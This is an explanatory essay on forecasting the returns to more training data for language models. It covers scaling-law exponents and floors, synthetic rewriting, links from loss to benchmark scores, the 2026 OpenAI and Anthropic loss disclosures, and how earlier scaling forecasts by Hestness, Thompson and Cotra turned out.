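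The 5.17 figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best combination that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times the data. Running it would take a lot of compute, but much of the gain can be transferred to a smaller model. When they trained one 300-million-parameter model on text generated by eight others of the same size, it kept 83% of the improvement.

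A forecaster needs to know which part of the learning curve changed. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve for each recipe. All the exponents b were between 0.23 and 0.24, and all the floors were between 1.89 and 1.96. The better recipes therefore mainly lowered the coefficient a. A reduction of about a third in a corresponds to a 5.17-fold saving in data. If this holds for larger corpora, the recipe saves the same proportion of data at every size. But each curve has only four points, and for the better recipes each point is the limit of another fitted curve, so a fivefold saving at trillions of tokens is still speculative.

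Other kinds of regularisation can add to the gain. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained their models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data. They found that having less unique data hurt large models more than small ones, so a developer should measure the returns to data at or near the intended model size.

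### Choosing which examples to use

Selecting examples can make error fall faster than a power law. The threshold classifier's average error is about 1/(2n) with n random labelled examples. Suppose instead that the developer has 1,000 unlabelled examples and can choose which ones to label. Labelling the middle one shows which half contains the threshold, labelling the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter, and so on. After about ten labels, the developer can work out the other 990 and gets the same classifier as labelling all 1,000 would give.

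The error therefore falls exponentially with the number of labels, but still only as 1/n with the number of examples collected. Halving it again takes one more label and another 1,000 unlabelled examples. Selection reduces the amount of labelling and training, but it still requires a large pool.

Sorscher and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks in 2022. In a simplified model, they showed that error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the developer keeps the hardest ones and discards a growing share as the pool grows. Discarding a fixed share or using an unreliable measure of difficulty eventually brings back the power law. With a small pool, keeping the easiest examples is better, because the hard ones do not show the general pattern. On ImageNet, most existing measures of difficulty worked poorly, but a new one let them discard about 20% of the photographs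 without losing accuracy, which is useful but far from an exponential improvement.

Goyal and colleagues showed in 2024 that the best amount of filtering for web data depends on the amount of computation used for training. Strict filtering helps when training is short, but longer training repeats the small filtered set so often that a larger, less selective set gives better results. If a filter keeps a tenth of the text, a run long enough to cover the whole corpus once will go through the filtered text ten times.

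Better data can still help more than better models. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. The oldest collection contained about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest drew on far more of the web, with trained classifiers picking out useful text. At the largest training budget, better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

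That budget was 10^19 arithmetic operations, and training Chinchilla took about 60,000 times as many. Patel and Han suggest that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They measured scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than losses, because losses on different collections are not comparable. Some modern filters select text expected to improve a model's performance, so part of the gain may come from a closer match to such tests. The experiment also doesn't measure how better models make very large training runs possible.

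Filtering changes the data source, so a developer cannot forecast the resulting gain from a curve fitted to the old data. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on a heavily filtered version of their web text, the exponent b rose from 0.43 to 0.46 and the floor fell from 1.84 to 1.69. The floor probably fell partly because the filtered text is easier to predict.

### Text written by models

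If synthetic tokens were as good as fresh ones, adding them would continue the learning curve. They could instead shift the curve to a lower loss, or bend it so that further tokens reduce the loss less and less. The best evidence concerns rewriting, in which a language model turns an existing document into, for example, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, found that adding rewritten text to the training data shifts the loss predictably. In their formula, the floor c depends on the share of rewritten text, while the exponent b stays the same. They fitted the formula to small runs, counting the compute used to produce the rewrites, and used it to choose the share for a much larger run. The best share rose from under 10% at the smallest compute budget to 32% at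 10^22 operations, which was 33 times the largest budget in the fit. The measured loss for the larger run was within 1.1% of the forecast.

The gains differed greatly between kinds of text, as these losses in bits per byte show:

| Test text | No rewrites | 32% rewrites | The model that wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| General web pages | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
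| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Rewrites helped most with code, which was scarce in the original corpus but not in the rewriting model's training data. They did not help with general web pages. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from knowledge the rewriting model had gained from its own 11 trillion training tokens. The new model still did better than the rewriting model on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training computation, so the rewriting model's ability did not strictly limit the new model's.

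Rewriting can help even when the rewriting model is trained on no outside data. In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues used only 5 billion tokens of natural text and trained the rewriting model on the same tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on natural text alone got worse after three passes. Adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run on natural text alone at every model size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters.

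Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with up to 600 million parameters on paraphrases and on repeated text. Both kinds of extra token helped less as their number grew, and the total benefit approached a limit. Extrapolating their formula, they conclude that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

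This seems to conflict with the gains that Roberts and colleagues found, but the amount of natural text per parameter differs. Under the formula from Qin and colleagues, paraphrases add at most about 3% to the effective data of a 7-billion-parameter model with 20 natural tokens per parameter. For a 3-billion-parameter model with only 5 billion natural tokens, or about 1.7 per parameter, they could add roughly four times the original amount. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also reports large gains when natural text is very scarce. With 200 million natural tokens, synthetic text lowered loss by at least 0.06 more for a 1.5-billion-parameter model than for a 300-million-parameter one.

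The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 models, found that training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same loss as web text 5 to 10 times as fast. Mixtures that included textbooks written from scratch by a model showed signs of "model collapse", a decline in quality from training on model output. A forecaster can therefore expect rephrased text to shift the curve when natural text is scarce or lacks important subjects, but should not count synthetic tokens in n as if they were fresh data.

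### How many doublings are left

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their estimate already accounts for low-quality text and for several passes over the rest. A training set of 30 trillion tokens would have to double 3.3 times to reach 300 trillion, or between 1.7 and 5.1 times to reach the ends of the range. Under stricter quality standards, there may be no doublings left, since Chudnovsky and colleagues say the high-quality public text used for the most advanced models is already exhausted.

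At b = 1/3, using the whole 300 trillion tokens would reduce the part of the loss caused by limited data to about 46% of its present value. New writing will add little to the stock soon, because at 3% growth a year the stock takes about 23 years to double. If computation keeps growing fourfold a year and developers increase model size and data equally, the demand for text will double every year. It would then take a little over three years to go through the 3.3 doublings that use up the stock.

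## From predicted error to predicted capability

For some classifiers, predicted error is enough to tell how useful the classifier will be. If a spam filter's error falls from 5% to 3%, its users will find fewer emails in the wrong folder. But people want language models to write programs and solve problems, and loss on held-out text measures neither. To forecast the benefit of more training text, developers therefore use a scaling law to predict loss from training set size, then another formula to predict success at a task from loss.

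The link from loss to task success is usually the weaker of the two. Loss is an average over many tokens and changes smoothly. Success at one task depends on a few of those tokens, on how the test is scored, and on any training after pretraining.

### A formula for task error

In 2024, Gadre and colleagues proposed a formula for this link:

task error = E₀ − G·e^(−q·loss)

E₀ is the error of a model with very high loss, usually the error from guessing. G and q are positive constants that the forecaster fits to existing models. Since e^(−loss) is 1 divided by the perplexity, the formula amounts to a power law in perplexity.

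As an invented example, suppose a test has four options per question, so E₀ is 75%, and a fit gives G = 4 and q = 1.

| Loss | Task error | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 62.9% | |
| 3.0 | 55.1% | 7.8 points |
| 2.5 | 42.2% | 12.9 points |
| 2.0 | 20.9% | 21.3 points |

Equal falls in loss bring larger and larger gains on the test, which can offset some of the diminishing returns to data. This can't continue indefinitely, because the formula gives zero error at a loss of 1.67 and negative error below that. The real curve must bend somewhere, and points measured at higher losses do not show where.

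Mistakes in the loss forecast also cause mistakes in the predicted task error. If the true loss will be 2.5 and the scaling law gives 2.4, the forecast is off by 4%, about what Choshen and colleagues found for the best scaling-law forecasts. The predicted task error is then 38.7% instead of 42.2%, even if the formula that converts loss to task error is exactly right.

Gadre and colleagues fitted both steps to a collection of 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the loss of two large training runs from experiments that used 300 times less computation. Predicting task error required larger experiments, which used only 20 times less computation than the target run. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the predicted average error over 17 tasks was within a relative 3% of the measured value on each of three text collections. Predictions for single tasks were often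 off by more than 10%, and by as much as 80% for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage.

The choice of tasks helped produce a clean fit. Gadre and colleagues began with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which a model with 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 percentage points above chance. This is a sensible way to select tasks, but it leaves out those that current models cannot do at all, which are often the ones a developer is most curious about.

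Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) went back to all 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) followed a regular curve. On the others, as models grew, scores fell, rose and then fell, improved suddenly, or were too noisy or flat to show a trend. They also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training dataset looked better for a task.

The two results are compatible because irregularities in single tasks can cancel in an average, but a developer who cares about one task can't rely on that cancellation. The 39% is also not the chance that any future forecast will work. The models were small by current standards, and a task on which every model guesses shows no trend, regardless of how larger models would perform.

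### Why equal losses can hide different skills

In a multiple-choice test, a model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If more training raises the probability of the right option from 0.02 to 0.04 and that of a tempting wrong option from 0.01 to 0.05, the loss on the right option falls by 0.69, but the model now answers incorrectly. Loss on ordinary text doesn't measure the probabilities of those wrong options, because they never appear in the text.

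Averaging the loss over all tokens also hides improvements in individual skills. If one token in a thousand requires arithmetic and the loss on those tokens drops by 2 nats, the model gives the right digit about seven times the probability it did before, but this lowers the average loss by only 0.002. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change the average loss by far more than that.

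In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without first predicting the loss. They keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and find that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law on several popular tasks. This direct forecast extrapolated better than the two-step one, probably because it avoids combining the errors of two fits.

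However, when the ratio of data to model size is fixed, the model grows along with the data, so the curve shows the combined return to both. Someone deciding whether to buy more text for a model of a given size still needs to know how much of the gain comes from the text.

### Jumps in the metric and jumps in the model

Some tasks seem impossible to forecast because success stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises steeply. Wei and colleagues described many such cases in 2022 and called them emergent abilities. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the jump comes from the scoring method or from the model itself.

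Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that scoring explains most of it. Take an answer of ten tokens that counts only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability p^10:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When answers are scored all-or-nothing, steady progress per token can look like a long failure followed by a sudden jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers, the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved smoothly with model size.

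In 2024, Du and colleagues included a threshold in their model of how task scores depend on loss. They plotted scores against loss for language models of several sizes and found that models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. This supports using loss to predict task scores. But on some tasks, including exam questions and school mathematics, scores stayed at guessing level until the loss fell below about 2.2. The threshold remained even under scoring rules that gave partial credit.

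This is good evidence that smoother scoring does not remove every jump, but it isn't conclusive. A partial-credit score for a multiple-choice question still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so it can stay flat while the model's knowledge of the right answer improves. Jumps may also have more than one cause. A task could show a real jump if it needs a single skill that the model learns abruptly, as in Michaud and colleagues' experiments, while a jump on a task that needs ten correct tokens in a row could disappear under partial credit.

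A forecaster needs a measurement that changes before the jump. The probability of the correct answer may already be rising while accuracy is zero. Repeated attempts can also help, since a success rate of 0.1% would probably go undetected in 50 tries but is fairly easy to measure in 10,000. If all such measurements are flat, the learning curve is still in its guessing region for that task and can't be used to predict when the jump will happen or how much training data it will take. The value of 2.2 can't be applied to another model family, since it depends on the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used.

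### Small errors over long tasks

The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring also applies to work that takes many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses it to argue that small gains in accuracy can be worth much more than they seem. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, it finishes H steps without a mistake with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives

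H = ln(1/2) / ln(p)

For a small step error e = 1 − p, this is about 0.69/e.

| Accuracy per step | Steps with even odds of success | Steps with 90% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of the tasks that the model can finish, though the gain might look like a plateau on a benchmark of single steps. The same logic gives some support to the curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, because if a task has a fixed number of steps and the step error follows a power law without a floor, the logarithm of the success rate also follows a power law.

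The argument changes how the gains look, but not how much a given amount of data reduces the error. Task length H grows by the same factor as the step error shrinks, so if the error has no floor, H is proportional to n^b. At b = 1/3, doubling the task length takes eight times the data, and at b = 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. An error floor limits task length, so if 0.2% of steps go wrong however much data the model has seen, its chance of completing a task falls below 50% beyond about 346 steps.

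This assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Each assumption can be wrong, and the resulting biases in predicted capability do not all go in the same direction.

Models can correct some of their errors. If a model with 99% accuracy per step corrects nine tenths of its errors before they do harm, its effective accuracy is 99.9%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Accuracy can also fall during a task. If the error rate per step starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 percentage points with each step, the chance of success falls to 50% after about 47 steps. Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has 98% accuracy per step on half of all tasks and 100% on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it completes 62% of 69-step tasks, and its success rate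 stays above 50% at any length.

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption that the error rate is constant across steps. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named a few words at each turn and asked for an updated running total. The models had the plan and all the facts they needed, so failures came from carrying out the steps. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on the first turn. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on. The models' own earlier mistakes were part of the cause, since later answers got worse when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of previous turns. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided it.

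Real tasks do not come in uniform steps, so researchers often measure their length by the time a skilled person needs. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined these estimates with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The difficulty of a task for AI hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant chance of error per minute would not produce that flat stretch, so the compounding formula is best treated as a rough guide to why long tasks are sensitive to small errors, and it cannot convert a loss forecast into a number of hours.

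### OpenAI's loss series

Until late 2026, outsiders had little chance to compare loss with capability in the strongest models, because developers kept the losses secret. On November 22, OpenAI published a series of losses going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for perplexity as a shared measure of progress that could inform safety standards across developers. He regards most other methods as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

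According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37%. This rises to 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76. The gains compound across tokens, so over a 100-token passage, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about three million times as probable.

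Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, or a typical probability of about one half. This forecast has two steps, and the second is unusually vague because it does not specify which tasks the models will be able to do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. It is much easier to match a loss of 0.76 with new mathematics after the fact than to predict the next such result.

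Loss has recently started falling much faster. In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. That factor depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as about 4 to 10.

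An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, it would take one and a half to two and a half years. The recent rate is based on less than a year of data, so forecasts that use it assume that whatever caused the faster improvement will continue.

### Why this is not a learning curve

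OpenAI's chart shows loss against time. It does not establish a scaling law, because each model in the series may differ from the last in training text, size, design and training computation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data but would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. A chart of loss against training set size would be even more useful for forecasting the returns to data, but OpenAI has not published one.

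The chart shows little about the returns to more data. Suppose that more fresh data alone had lowered the loss from 0.91 to 0.76, with b = 1/3. This would have taken 1.7 times the data if the error floor were zero, 4 times if it were 0.5, and 43 times if it were 0.7. The series does not determine the floor for OpenAI's code, and the assumption that only the data changed is certainly wrong.

Anthropic's disclosures suggest how much training methods matter. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, often far less. Outsiders had generally assumed more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If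 he is right, much of the fall in loss over time came from improvements in methods, which a data-scaling curve holds fixed.

### Equal loss, unequal capability

On December 4, Anthropic replied with its own loss series. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. He objects that the published loss is measured before the next stage, reinforcement learning, and so cannot reflect the improvement made there. In that stage, a model attempts tasks and its developer rewards successful attempts, which teaches it to reason and to write working code.

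Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI built by combining many benchmarks. 机器之心 and other outlets reproduced the figures:

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
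| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units, so only losses from the same developer are comparable. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configurations, so small differences between the companies' scores are unreliable.

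Within OpenAI's series, three models with almost the same loss are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. Someone who had forecast o3's loss perfectly would have learned almost nothing about how it differed from GPT-4o. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a low loss usually guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't limit how much more a model can have. Pretraining gives a model some ability, and later training can add a great deal more.

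Loss still has some predictive value. The models with the lowest losses in each series are also the most capable, and Raschka is struck by how well log-perplexity tracks perceived performance. A forecaster needs to estimate how much of the improvement in capability is accounted for by loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov relates loss to capability for models whose weights anyone can download. He measured the loss of the base model behind each of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula using only that loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in the models' capability scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. Progress at constant loss was therefore about 52% as fast as total progress, with a 95% interval from 35% to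 75%.

Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models. He isn't sure it does. A developer that could no longer lower its loss might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would speed up progress at constant loss. The effects of loss and release date are also hard to separate, because there are only 19 models and later ones tend to have lower losses. Even so, the estimate fits Kaplan's examples and is a reason to include a date, or some measure of later training, in any formula that predicts capability from loss.

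### What happened in 2026

Oddly, the loss and the capability scores sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. OpenAI's loss barely moved in that period, and Mowshowitz notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Then, in early 2026, the loss began to fall several times faster, but the capability indices show no matching change.

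Reinforcement learning is the usual explanation for the first half of this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speed-up to around the time developers adopted reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. One of its four measures, from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* adds that only OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024, and that Anthropic's had a similar acceleration in late 2025. A change that the two companies made at different times, such as adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, would produce this pattern.

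The sudden fall in loss is harder to explain, and some of it could come from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's series does not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. If each new token covers 5% more code, an equally good model has a loss per token about 5% higher, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. This could have hidden real progress in 2024 and exaggerated the contrast with 2026, but the tokenizer change cannot by itself produce a break two years later.

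The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different worry. OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase, and recent models train on more code, so their losses may have fallen faster on this code than on text in general. Ivanov checked this on open models with nine data sets of web text, code and other material, and it made little difference to his result. But he also found that losses on single data sets did not always agree so well, and OpenAI's test data are a small set from one source. Ivanov's check weakens the objection, but OpenAI could settle it by publishing the same series for other kinds of text.

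gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks the break is real and needs no special explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A new model in March 2026, known as Spud, then put two years of research into use at once, and OpenAI had plenty of unused computation for making the next models larger. On this account, the steep stretch is a delayed catch-up and would flatten once the backlog runs out, whereas a lasting change in the pace of research would keep the loss falling quickly through 2027.

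Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. The size of the change depends on which models are counted. In the published values, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell at about twice that rate up to the unreleased November model. If only released models are counted, the series ends with Fable 5.2 at 0.237, and the fall since April is 0.013 instead of 0.025. Anthropic, which had no long pause in pretraining, therefore shows at most a mild break in trend, as gw's explanation would lead one to expect.

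In a note on December 5, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation for why capability did not speed up when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. METR describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. According to Techkoll's summary, the researchers hypothesise that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. Benchmark scores depend on both, because the tests behind the indices let models use as many output tokens as are useful. On this hypothesis, OpenAI's models improved mainly in their use of output tokens in some periods and mainly in loss in others, so overall capability could have risen steadily while the loss was first flat and then fell steeply.

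The hypothesis is plausible and agrees with Kaplan's observation that reinforcement learning raised scores at almost constant loss. But it uses two factors to explain one index, so it could fit many different histories. Researchers could test it by giving each model in OpenAI's series the same tasks with the same small limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should rise little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then sharply from early 2026, when the loss began to fall steeply.

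## How earlier forecasts turned out

Some forecasts based on scaling laws are now old enough to compare with what happened. The four below were made between 2019 and 2023, on subjects ranging from how many photographs an image classifier needs to when AI might transform the economy.

A scaling forecast can be wrong in three ways. The forecaster may use the wrong curve, for example one that leaves out the error floor. This is the only one of the three errors that more careful curve fitting helps with. The curve may also be right for the methods and data of its time, but researchers then find better methods or data. Or the loss may fall as predicted, but the forecaster misjudges what a model with that loss can do.

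### Data for five tasks

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019), Hestness and colleagues extended the learning curves that Baidu researchers had measured in 2017. They chose target error rates with the help of machine learning experts and earlier estimates of the lowest possible error, then calculated how much data and how large a model each target would require.

| Task | Error or loss at the time | Target | Exponent b | Data needed | Model size needed |
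|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 0.066 | 100 times | 23 times |
| Predicting the next character | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 0.092 | 971 times | 456 times |
| Translation | 28% | 12% | 0.128 | 750 times | 90 times |
| Speech recognition | 9.5% | 4% | 0.291 | 33 times | 6.6 times |
| Image classification | 19.4% | 5% | 0.309 | 81 times | 12 times |

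The speech figure does not follow from the listed exponent, which gives a factor of about 20. More seriously, all five calculations assume an error floor of zero. Hestness and colleagues set the two language targets near estimates of the entropy of English, which is the loss of the best possible predictor. If those estimates were right, the floor was about as high as the targets, and no amount of text would have been enough to reach them.

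A missing floor can stay hidden for a long time. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares the 2020 scaling law for language models, which has no floor, with the Chinchilla law, which has one. The two formulas give these losses:

| Training computation (operations) | No floor | With a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 |
| 10^30 | 0.83 | 1.72 |

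The curves stay within 0.05 of each other over the first hundredfold increase, but by 10^30 operations one predicts less than half the loss of the other.

Developers have since trained language models on far more text than the forecasts called for. The word-level target required 77 billion words, and current training sets hold trillions of tokens. Some models may also have come close to the character-level target. Models that Roberts and colleagues trained partly on rewritten text reached 0.72 bits per byte on Wikipedia, which is about the same in bits per character because a byte of English text is nearly always one character. The comparison is rough because the 2019 figures refer to different text.

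Hestness and colleagues were right that language would need far more data than images or speech. But they expected the models to be recurrent networks, and they urged hardware designers to build chips with much more memory for them. Transformers replaced recurrent networks instead, so developers had little reason to build the projected word model, which would have taken about 84 years per pass over the data on a single chip.

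For images, Google researchers had already trained classifiers on 300 times as many photographs as earlier data sets contained, well above the projected factor of 81. Yet *ImageNet Classification Advances in 2025* (2025), an AI-written summary and so a weak source, reports that the best ImageNet error was still about 9% in November 2025. The test is also imperfect because the extra images came from other sources. Still, an error floor would explain the shortfall.

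### The price of a lower ImageNet error

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, forecast computation instead of data. Their theoretical argument starts from the 1/√n rate of learning theory, which means an exponent b of 1/2:

1. Halving the error takes four times as many examples.
2. Neural networks work best with more parameters than examples, so the network also has to be four times as large.
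3. Training computation is proportional to examples times parameters, so it grows 16-fold.

Computation therefore rises with the fourth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error. This is not a true minimum, although Thompson and colleagues treat it as the best that deep learning could achieve. The 1/√n rate comes from worst-case guarantees, and actual learning curves can be steeper.

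They then collected 1,058 research papers and fitted the same kind of relation to published results. For ImageNet, the computation for a single pass through the network rose with about the ninth power of performance. An estimate based on processors, their speed and their running time gave roughly the fourteenth power. The choice makes an enormous difference to the cost of lowering the error from 11.5%, the best at the time, to 5%:

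| Basis | Power | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, with b = 1/2 | 4 | 28 times |
| Fit to computation per pass | 9 | about 1,800 times |
| Fit to total hardware use | 14 | about 116,000 times |

The published projection was that computation would have to increase by a factor of 10^5, at a cost of about $100 billion. That factor matches an exponent of 14. The estimated exponent was 9, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9, which corresponds to between about 340 and 107,000 times the computation. An exponential formula fitted the past results about equally well and put the cost at 10^19 dollars.

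Each point in the two fits is a different published model, and ImageNet stayed at about 1.2 million training photographs, so neither fit is a learning curve. The theory describes networks that grow along with their data, but the fits mostly show what researchers gained by using more computation on much the same data. In that case, the computation needed to reduce error should rise more steeply than the theory predicts, and this steeper rise is only weak evidence about the returns to more photographs.

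Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay these sums. They gave the figures to show how much more efficient methods and hardware would have to become. An ImageNet error of about 9% is consistent with that view, but if the error has a floor above 5%, no amount of spending would reach the target.

Their broader warning, that computing needs would soon hold deep learning back, has not come true so far. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, quotes Epoch AI's estimates that computation for the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and that better methods tripled the value of each operation every year.

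Thompson and colleagues had some evidence of this in their own data. When they added a time trend, three years of better methods were worth as much as ten times the computation. At that rate, 15 years of progress would cover the factor of 10^5 without extra spending. They doubted that the trend applied to the most advanced models, and their cost projections assumed that methods would not improve. The main error in forecasts for deep learning as a whole therefore arose because methods improved and budgets grew much larger.

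### Transformative AI and the human brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six guesses at the computation required, each with a biological reference point. Three of them, with 65% of the total weight, rely on a scaling law:

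training computation = F × H × K·N^0.8

F is the number of operations the model performs while processing as much as a person would in one second. Cotra set it at about 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. N is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, based on the usual ratio of operations to parameters in neural networks. K·N^0.8 is the number of training examples. H is the length of each example, meaning how long the model must act before its developer can tell whether a change has improved it. Cotra thought values of H from a second to several years were plausible, which put the median computation between 10^31 and 10^38 operations.

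She then estimated when someone could pay for this. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending would grow until a single training run cost 1% of the largest economy's output. She arrived at a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

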